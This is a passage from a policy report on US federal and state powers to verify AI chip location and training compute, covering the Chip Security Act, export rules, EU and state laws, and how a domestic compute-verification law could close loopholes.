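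The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is similarly limited, because it covers only transactions in which a foreign party has an interest. Once the president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block or regulate these transactions and require records of them under oath. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used these powers to propose that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finalised the proposal when Biden left office. A final rule would have covered foreign customers of US cloud companies but not American developers.

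### Voluntary testing, then a compulsory letter

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration did not require developers to report anything about training. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It calls for agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks, without considering training compute. Under the order, the section on this scheme may not be read as authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

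The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists weaknesses of the scheme: major developers might decline to take part, the definition might cover too few models, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner would make access compulsory at least 21 days before release. Both the order and the bill give officials a finished or nearly finished model to test, but not the records of the chips that trained it.

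Ten days later, at 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. It had done so by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

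The trigger was an Amazon researcher's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Officials feared the workaround would help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that models that had been on the market for months had the same weakness.

Commerce could act so fast because export law allows it to send a company an "is-informed" letter, telling it that a particular activity now needs a licence. Lawfare explains that these letters take effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly for chip exports to China. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog reports that Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.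 According to the essay, Anthropic had a plausible defence, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

Nobody tested that defence. On 26 June Commerce let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). None of the commitments listed in the letter was about training compute.

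The episode shows that officials can, within hours, stop a company from offering a model, but it is weaker evidence that they could find out how the company trained one. The models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces, stayed on servers in the United States while customers used the models over the internet. Reddie considers it unsettled whether such access is an export. R Street, which criticised the order, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That is a reasonable objection to controlling models, and it also helps explain why so many proposals start with chips.

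The government can get some results just by asking. OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and first offered it to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI may not have seen the request as entirely optional, because a rival had just lost two products overnight.

The administration returned to voluntary promises on 29 September, when President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor could usefully examine chip records if a company agreed,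 but would have no remedy if the company refused, because the accord has no legal force.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule, in force since 19 November, comes closest to regulating how companies use chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran. The requirement also covers subsidiaries elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

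The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit equals about 760 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of roughly 750. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform a little under 10^25 operations in a year, about a tenth of a 10^26-operation training run. The limit is therefore low enough to catch preparations for frontier training, along with many customers whose work is unrelated to it.

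A chip supplier has to learn how the data centre screens its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask, whereas BIS would struggle to question every foreign data centre directly. Suppliers also have to ask about the customers' own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule covers a data centre whose customer is outside China but trains models for a Chinese company.

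Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Suppliers who use that exemption must report to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, the reports cover the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. BIS can use them to build a partial inventory of American companies' chips in those countries, but they don't include what the chips are used for after they arrive.

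One exemption does depend on what the chips are used for. A data centre can serve a Chinese company without a licence if the chips run only "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much processing capacity it gets and what checks the supplier made. BIS will have to judge largely from paperwork whether the chips run only recommender systems. The recomputation and power sensors described earlier would be a natural way to test this, but the exemption does not require them.

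Parts of the rule are unclear. Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, but the provision does not define "significant volume". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is also uncertain whether an operator must add together the computing it sells to separate restricted customers. BIS claims that an older rule already covered data centres where a restricted company used more than half of the computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

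The rule does not cover ordinary domestic training by American developers. It also removes the Biden administration's export classification for model weights, so the written rules again apply mainly to chips.

### What states and the EU ask about compute

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It requires more of developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer needs to know its compute total to tell whether the law applies, but it does not have to publish the figure. The state's attorney general can sue over violations and could seek chip records as evidence, but the law does not give officials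 the right to inspect those records routinely.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach and requires large developers to register with a state office. Illinois's SB 315 is the third of these state laws on frontier safety. The laws mainly address how developers manage risk, so an auditor checking whether a company had followed its safety plan would not add up its chip-hours unless the plan included a commitment about them. Congress might also preempt such laws.

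The EU AI Act requires more. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, which 2,900 H100s could perform in a hundred days under the earlier assumptions. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also keep technical documents stating how many operations training took and how long it lasted, and give them to the EU's AI Office on request.

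Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, ask for its source code and appoint independent experts. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the articles on general-purpose models do not provide for inspectors to enter a data centre and meter its chips. The Commission can check whether a reported compute total is plausible for the model and compare it with other documents, but it would have trouble discovering a second run that the developer never disclosed.

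The act's duties also depend on a company placing its model on the European market, so a US company that trained a model only to speed up its own research might never have to report it. The people who signed the July letter consider this one of the most worrying cases.

### Faster to make and easier to undo

The main argument for relying on existing powers is speed. LawAI warned that a new statute could be months or years away. Commerce's June letter, by contrast, changed what Anthropic's customers could do that same night, and the November rule took effect three days after BIS released it. An agency can also correct a badly chosen threshold without waiting for Congress, which matters because the compute used in frontier training is growing quickly.

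But an administration can drop such measures as quickly as it adopts them. The June controls lasted 18 days. A new president revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, and its successor rule never took effect. Such gaps would undermine compute accounting, since a large company could finish a 10^26 run during a three-month lapse. Competitors that had agreed to limit their training also couldn't be sure that the checks would survive the next election.

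Congress seems to see some value in writing executive policy into law. According to the reporter Maggie Eastland, congressional leaders have agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, and the act includes its own provisions against Chinese companies remotely using advanced chips overseas. She describes the November rule as a first step in that direction. A statute would outlast the administration, although an agency that dislikes the law could still neglect to enforce it.

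Executive action still seems worthwhile for a first survey. If the Defense Production Act is in force, BIS could ask the largest developers and cloud companies to list their chips and break down how they used them over the past year. That would give Congress better figures for choosing thresholds. Turning the survey into permanent monitoring would require a much broader reading of the act, which recent court rulings on agency power make riskier.

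### Which claims still need a statute?

The gap is widest for how much computing the chips did and for what purpose, the two claims that matter most to limits on training. The table covers U.S. federal powers and excludes what companies offer voluntarily.

| Claim | What officials can compel now | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Export records, monthly reports on some shipments and checks on foreign buyers; possibly a one-off domestic survey | A lasting register of large domestic clusters, and routine proof that exported chips stay where they should |
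| Control | Ownership and customer checks for overseas data centres | A standing duty on US cloud companies to identify their large domestic customers |
| Amount | Processing capacity sold to restricted foreign customers; possibly past usage, through a survey | Regular reports of chip-hours and training operations, with a right to audit them |
| Purpose | Suppliers' filings about exempt overseas uses, and inquiries into training for restricted companies | Proof of whether domestic chips did training or inference, with power to rerun work and install sensors |

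The word "possibly" in the table refers to section 705. A president could read its inspection clause broadly and send auditors into American data centres. A company could object that the government was using a defence supply law to run a permanent system of AI regulation. Until a court ruled, the company and its competitors would not know whether the inspections could continue.

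## How far would the Chip Security Act go?

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a way to show that advanced chips sold abroad have not ended up in China or another restricted country. On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair and the last person whose approval it needed, had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

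Congressional leaders had not yet published that version of the defence bill, and both chambers still had to vote on it. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law.

The same package includes two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would have US officials negotiate with allies over limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, and then impose controls directly on foreign suppliers.

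### From committee to the defence bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, Foster and colleagues, 2025) in May 2025. It had eight original backers, four from each party. Huizenga drafted a version for that year's defence bill, but it did not become law.

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost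 the government $12 million through 2031.

In June Huizenga submitted a revised text as an amendment to the House's defence bill, which the House passed 216–212 in July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). Senators meanwhile planned to put all three chip bills in their "manager's amendment", a package of changes with leadership support, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Jim Banks's office. By November The Korea Times, in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, described all three bills as part of the Senate's version. It also reported that the administration had commented on and suggested wording for the other two bills but endorsed none of the three.

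Pressure to act grew that month because of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what US firms may sell them.

### What the drafts would require

Huizenga's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) has changed a good deal. The table compares it with two later versions he wrote for the defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Lawmakers circulated further revisions in November, but people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the chip bills changed very little in the final negotiations. So the June 2026 text is a reasonable guide to what Congress will vote on.

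| | May 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Advanced chips on export-control lists, and computers that contain them | Similar, but Commerce can limit the rule to products marketed for AI data centres | Listed data-centre chips and close equivalents, excluding ordinary processors and network switches |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and a draft rule after 270 |
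| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Permit location verification | Show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a restricted country |
| Permitted mechanisms | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure | The same, with examples: site audits, company certifications and timed signals | Similar examples; Commerce can set different requirements by region and company |
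| Reporting | Licence holders must report a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | Commerce may require a report when a check fails |
| Further mechanisms | Study within a year, including "workload verification methods"; Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Study within two years, with no mention of workloads; Commerce must require any improvements it identifies | First study within two years, then one a year for three years; Commerce may require improvements |
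| Kill switches | No limit; the study covers ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Nothing directs Commerce to require them | The same |

The Act's clause on kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, is weaker than a ban. It says that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works. Commerce therefore has no duty under the Act to require one, but it keeps its other export powers. The June text treats location checks that need physical changes to a chip the same way.

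The June text would give Commerce more discretion than the original bill, which would have required it to put location verification on every covered chip. Commerce could instead accept a periodic inventory by a reliable company. It could also waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification, but only if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness.

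Huizenga's June amendment broadens one of Commerce's powers. All three versions of the bill let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it, but the two 2025 versions let it demand information for that record only from licence holders. The amendment extends this to anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards the exported chips.

If the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026, the report to Congress would be due in late July 2027 and the final rule at the end of that year. Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to finish its first study of improvements, and until the end of 2030 to require any of them.

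### How a timed signal shows where a chip is

The June amendment names "ping-based location verification" as one acceptable mechanism. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took.
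4. It converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 1 ms puts the chip within 100 km of the server. The random number prevents the owner from recording an answer in advance. An owner can delay a reply and make a chip seem further away, but has no way to make it seem closer while the key stays inside the chip. (A microwave link carries signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would draw the circle at 150 km.)

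Real replies take longer than the formula suggests because cables don't run in straight lines, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign. Three extra milliseconds add 300 km to the radius. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. Export enforcement often needs only a rough location. Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest part of China. If a server there gets a reply from a chip in southern Malaysia within 5 ms, the chip is at most 500 km away, or 750 km with the more cautious assumption, so it can't be in China.

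A chip's location is harder to verify near the Chinese border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server in the city would need a reply from the chip within about 1 ms to rule out that it had been moved across the border. That leaves very little time for signing and routing.

Someone who extracted a chip's key could put it in an ordinary computer near the server and ship the chip elsewhere. The check also can't show why a chip has stopped answering. The chip may be in Shenzhen, broken or switched off, so the June text requires Commerce to give companies a reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they have to report a failure.

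### How many chips are smuggled?

Nobody knows precisely how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that the number in 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle figure of 140,000.

The range matters for frontier training. If the chips were all H100s, by the earlier arithmetic 10,000 of them would need about 290 days for a run of 10^26 operations, while 140,000 working together could do it in three weeks. Smuggled chips probably don't work together, since they reach many buyers in small lots. But the estimate is too imprecise to show whether smuggling supplies a modest share of China's training compute or is one of its main sources.

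Criminal cases give firmer numbers for individual schemes. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes charges against three people over a plot to send 600 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $170 million, to China. That is about $283,000 each, roughly the price of a server containing eight such chips, so the 600 were probably servers. If so, the case involved about 4,800 chips.

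In another case the article describes, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. The dummies might have fooled an inspector who counted boxes and read labels, but they would have failed a check that required each chip to sign a random number. The Act permits either kind of check, so how much smuggling it catches will depend heavily on which checks Commerce accepts for which buyers.

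The Act's test is for illegal diversion, so chips delivered to Chinese buyers through approved sales would pass it. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, more than six times the middle estimate for smuggling in 2024. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA says it has since stopped selling H200s to China.

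### Objections from NVIDIA and others

Much of the technology industry has opposed the bill, partly over security concerns. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* points out that the same chips are sold in the United States and allied countries. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate chips in military or infrastructure systems, or even disable them.

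The later drafts address part of this concern. They drop the study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, and they do not direct Commerce to require anything that undermines a chip's cybersecurity (the June version says "meaningfully" undermines). Site audits add no code to the chip, so they give attackers no new way in, but timed signals need software or firmware that responds to an outside server. If a manufacturer put that code in every chip, American-owned chips would have it too. It would be sensible for Commerce to have independent specialists attack such a system before requiring it.

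Another objection is that foreign customers might not trust American chips that report their location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied the allegation and argued publicly against building kill switches or back doors into chips. A data centre operator in Jakarta or Riyadh who feared American surveillance could buy from Huawei instead, if Huawei had enough chips to sell.

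These customers might eventually get more chips with less paperwork in return for accepting a location check. The Act requires Commerce's reports to Congress to include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips that have the mechanisms. It is uncertain how buyers would weigh that against their distrust.

An industry group that includes NVIDIA had also doubted that tracking would work, calling it untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. Then, on 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds", customers that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. The software can track the location of chips for US government audits.

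NVIDIA's announcement makes it hard for the company to argue that location tracking is impossible. It is weaker evidence that tracking works against smugglers, who have a strong incentive to leave the software off the servers they plan to sell. NVIDIA could also drop the requirement once Congress loses interest, and the requirement doesn't bind other chip designers. A statute would fix these last two problems.

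### Is it a first step towards checking use?

A system for locating chips might later help to verify how they are used, because some of the work overlaps. Compute accounting depends on a complete list of chips, and the Act would let Commerce compile one for chips abroad, including who uses them. If Commerce required timed signals, many chips would answer outside servers with signed messages, and the keys that sign them could in principle also sign the workload certificates described earlier.

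The Act could also give BIS, which would probably run the system, practice in administrative work that a use-verification regime would routinely require. Its staff would learn to handle failed checks, tell a broken chip from a missing one, and arrange inspections in countries with their own data laws.

Commerce would decide how much of this happens. The June text says the department "may" keep the record and "may" require reports of failed checks. If it accepts periodic statements from companies, it may receive only those and no signed messages. The Megaspeed case is also a reminder that an agency has to act on what it finds. According to New York Times reporting cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated the company for months until NVIDIA's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

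The larger omissions come from the text itself, because the June amendment states that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. The record would therefore leave out the 100,000 H100s in the earlier Texas example and most of the chips that American developers use for their largest training runs. These are the main chips that a system for verifying frontier training would need to check.

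The bill also leaves out workloads. The original version, from May 2025, would have required Commerce to study "workload verification methods" within a year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from that July, appears to strike out the phrase, and the August version does not contain it. Commerce could still study any method it thinks would prevent unauthorised use of exported chips, but it would not have to consider workload verification.

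The June text directs Commerce to look for ways to verify whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed", which is the closest it comes to covering how chips are used. Access could include a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia. But the rule that follows a year later covers only diversion, and even a ban on illegal access would not limit what a lawful customer did with the chip.

The Act would therefore create perhaps half of a chip inventory and little of what is needed to verify how chips are used. Fleet Intelligence may be a more useful precedent. In December 2025, NVIDIA described optional fleet-monitoring software of this kind, which it said customers could also use to track power use and how busy their chips were. Those readings come from software on the customer's own machines, so an auditor could not rely on them alone, but they are closer to evidence of use than a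 chip's location is.

### Amendments that would close the gap

The easiest change would be for Congress to put "workload verification methods" back in the list of things Commerce must study, and ask it to test them on working clusters. This would place no duty on any company, and Huizenga and his seven original co-sponsors have already sponsored text that included the phrase.

A second amendment could change "may" to "shall" in the clause on records and require signed replies from the chips in any large shipment. Commerce would then have an inventory it could check electronically. Technical standards for those replies could allow for other signed information, so that a later law could use the same keys.

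To cover chips in the United States, Congress would have to create a new duty for owners of large domestic clusters to register their chips, keep records of use and let auditors examine them. Deleting the clause that excludes domestic chips would not be enough, because the Act's main duty applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, and its penalties come from export law.

Congress could require operators of large foreign clusters that use exported chips to keep job logs and hand them over on request. Commerce could first try out this requirement as a licence condition.

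It is probably too late to add any of these changes to this year's defence bill. Negotiators have settled the chip provisions, and reopening them could lose support that took 18 months to assemble. The changes could go into next year's defence bill or a separate law.

### Would the bill's supporters follow?

The case for the Act has been almost entirely about China. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, the chairman, Brian Mast, said exporters needed confidence that their chips would not reach the Chinese military, and called the effort part of "winning the AI Arms Race", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). A member who voted for it on those grounds might well oppose a law that let inspectors examine how American companies train their models, since slowing those companies could seem to help China.

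The drafting history supports the same conclusion. The workload study was dropped within about three months, and a later version added the clause on chips in the United States, which was not in the August 2025 draft. Both changes made it easier to present the bill as an anti-smuggling measure.

Trying to extend the Act to domestic use could also damage the location checks. Companies that had warned of surveillance could say they were right, and foreign buyers might wonder what the next amendment would add. Supporters of use verification still have an argument for building on the Act, because it will have an agency, a budget and a place in the annual defence bill, and they would have to secure all three for a new law.

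Still, a separate domestic law seems wiser. It could use the Act's technical standards and some of its staff, and lawmakers could openly debate whether the government should know how American companies use their chips. Only the study of workload verification looks safe to add to the Act, because it would not commit anyone to domestic inspections.

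## What would a law requiring verification of chip use have to contain?

A separate domestic law would have to settle many points that the Chip Security Act leaves to export law or does not cover. Inspectors would need a list of chips, the company's account of what those chips did, a way to test that account and a right to enter the building. Each of these is weak without the others, since inspectors with a warrant wouldn't know where to go without a list of data centres, and even a complete list would be of little use if a company could refuse entry and pay a trivial fine.

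The table gives the provisions in the order a drafter would probably write them.

| Provision | Main choice | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered chips and persons | Count chips by site, or by who controls them | A developer splits its chips among small sites |
| Registration | Reports from operators only, or from suppliers too | Auditors don't know the total capacity they are accounting for |
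| Declaration of workloads | Training only, or every large job | Inspectors have no claim to test |
| Standard of proof | A named technique, or a required result | Companies and inspectors argue over what counts as enough |
| Who verifies | Officials, private auditors or both | Companies check themselves |
| Access and inspection | Consent, warrants or a permanent presence | One refusal ends the inquiry |
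| Secrets and user data | What inspectors may see, keep and pass on | A leak exposes a model or its users |
| Penalties | Fixed sums, or a share of revenue | Breaking the law is cheaper than obeying it |
| Updating | Congress, an agency or a formula | Thresholds stop matching the technology |
| Funding and expiry | Taxes or fees; permanent or temporary | Nobody does the inspections, or they lapse |

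### Which chips count, and whose are they?

Export controls already define advanced data-centre chips by their performance, and a domestic law could use the same definition. The law should also set its threshold by total performance rather than by number of chips, because chips keep getting faster. A company could stay below a limit of 10,000 chips by buying 9,000 of a future model twice as fast as an H100. The total performance of 10,000 H100s is about 158 million in the unit that the November export rule uses, and a threshold set at that figure would represent the same amount of computing power as chips improve.

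Deciding which data centres to include is harder. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the readiness of measures for restricting AI development. They gave only a medium grade to identifying which data centres need monitoring, meaning that it still needs significant work before anyone could do it in the real world.

Suppose a law's duties begin at 10,000 chips per site, and a developer has four sites with 8,000 H100s each. None of the sites reaches the limit. At the usual assumption of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the four together could do this:

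32,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 = 1.28 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (1.28 × 10^19) ≈ 7.8 million seconds, or about 90 days

One site would need about a year. The four sites would have to exchange results over long cables, which would probably slow them down, but they could finish in 120 days even if they lost a quarter of their useful speed. The developer could also keep the cables short by building the sites on neighbouring plots. The 2023 executive order left a similar gap because its cluster threshold applied to a single data centre.

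Congress could close the gap by counting all chips under common control, including those held by a parent company, its subsidiaries and any joint venture it directs. The developer in the example would then be counted as having 32,000 chips, more than three times the limit, and all four sites would fall under the law. Congress could still exempt very small sites from inspection, as long as their chips counted towards the total.

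The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which lets international inspectors into American chemical plants, shows why that condition matters. Under the U.S. Code, a substance is exempt from reporting and routine inspection if it contains less than 10% of certain listed chemicals, or less than 80% of some others. A dilute chemical is generally harder to turn into a weapon, but a chip runs just as fast in a small building as in a large one.

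### The problem of rented chips

Suppose the developer owns 8,000 chips and rents 8,000 from each of three cloud companies. A test of ownership would again put the developer below the limit. The cloud companies may own enough chips to be covered by the law, but each would see only a quarter of the training run.

The law should count chips that a company uses as well as chips it owns. The owner knows where the chips are and who pays to use them, while the customer knows what they are used for, so both should report. Their reports need separate entries for owner and user so that the government does not count the same chip twice in its national total.

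A count of chips also misses short rentals. By the arithmetic above, a 10^26 run takes about 69 million H100-hours, which a developer could reach by using 32,000 chips for three months or renting 96,000 for one month. A limit on rented computing should therefore apply to chip-hours over a year, not to the number of chips on a given day.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that would suit such a law. Cloud companies would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a warning at one quarter of it would come after about 17 million chip-hours. The agency would have to add up the totals from different cloud companies, which it could do only if those companies checked who really owned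 each customer, since a developer could otherwise rent through several shell companies.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed duties on cloud companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether those customers meant to train one. The operators would also have had to keep records and be able to shut down the computing those customers were using.

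The bill sensibly put these duties on the companies that already hold the billing records. It works less well when a developer owns its data centre, because no separate operator is there to question the customer. The bill also relied on assessing what customers intended, whereas a verification law needs evidence of what the chips did. Since the bill never took effect, nobody knows how well operators would have carried out these duties.

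Some developers will rent chips abroad. A US agency may struggle to get records from a foreign cloud company, but it can require a US developer to report the chips it uses there and hand over its rental contracts. The main reporting duty should therefore fall on the developer, wherever its chips are.

### Registries of chips and clusters

A chip registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to the accounting that nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium. Each entry would need the chip's serial number, type, owner and location, and owners would have to report when they sold, moved or destroyed a chip. A cluster registry would record which chips an operator has connected, how fast the links between them are, and who uses them.

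If only operators reported, a company could hide chips by leaving them out. Suppliers should report their sales as well, so the agency can compare the two sets of figures. Suppose suppliers report selling 33,000 H100s to a developer that has registered 32,000. The missing 1,000 may be spares or broken units, and an inspector could ask to see them. If they are running somewhere else, they could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, an eighth of the computation in a 10^26-operation training run.

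Barnett and colleagues gave their highest grade to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, because they saw no technological obstacle. They want the tracking to cover past sales too, and warn that it will get harder if governments delay. A law would therefore need a one-off census of chips already in use. The census would miss some chips, but its main aim would be to find large groups of them, which are harder to hide.

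Congress would have to decide whether to publish any of the registry. Publishing it would let journalists and researchers find mistakes, but it would also show thieves and foreign intelligence services where the country's most valuable data centres are. The agency could publish national totals and keep the addresses confidential.

### Which workloads would companies declare?

A company should have to declare any large job, whatever it calls the work. If it had to declare only training, it could describe a training run as research or testing and report nothing. A threshold of one million H100-hours would cover jobs of roughly 1.4 × 10^24 operations or more, about 1.4% of a 10^26 run. The company could report smaller jobs as a total for each type of work.

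The declaration would state which chips the company planned to use, for how long and for what kind of work, and how many operations it expected to run. For training, it should also identify any existing model that the new one starts from or learns from. Afterwards the company would report the actual figures and keep the logs, so that an auditor could compare the plan with the records.

Quarterly reports alone would be too slow, because a large developer could start and finish a training run of 10^26 operations between two of them. If developers also had to declare their largest jobs in advance, inspectors could install a sensor or arrange to rerun part of the work. But this would reveal companies' plans to the government, and developers often change those plans with little warning. A short notice period, with a quick way to amend the declaration, seems a reasonable compromise.

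### When does training end?

Developers usually pre-train a language model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of selected data. Pre-training takes most of the computing and gives the model its broad abilities. If a law set a threshold of 10^26 operations but counted only pre-training, a developer could stay under it by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations and calling the next 3 × 10^25 fine-tuning.

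*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) compares how three measures treated fine-tuning. The 2023 executive order did not say whether it counted. SB 1047 would have counted it only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered the developer in the example. The EU's AI Act uses a cumulative total, and one of its recitals, which explain how to read the law, includes fine-tuning in that total.

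Counting all fine-tuning would be burdensome because many people fine-tune models, typically using less than 1% of the original training compute. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one step or several.

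They take that figure from a scaling law, an observed relationship between training compute and a model's errors in predicting text. They estimate that errors vary by about 1% by chance, so they look for a 2% improvement before concluding that a model has become more capable. On their formula, that takes this much computing relative to the original run:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The extra 14.4% rounds up to 15%. In the earlier example, the fine-tuning uses a third of the original compute, so it would count and bring the total to 1.2 × 10^26. A developer could still exploit the allowance, but could add at most 15% more uncounted compute to a model just below 10^26. A more serious weakness is that the formula measures average improvement. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge an exception, a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

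Distillation lets a smaller "student" model learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos assume that it can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. Their examples range from a 60% reduction to a fiftyfold one, and they note that the experiments were not designed to measure compute savings. They suggest applying the law to any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models.

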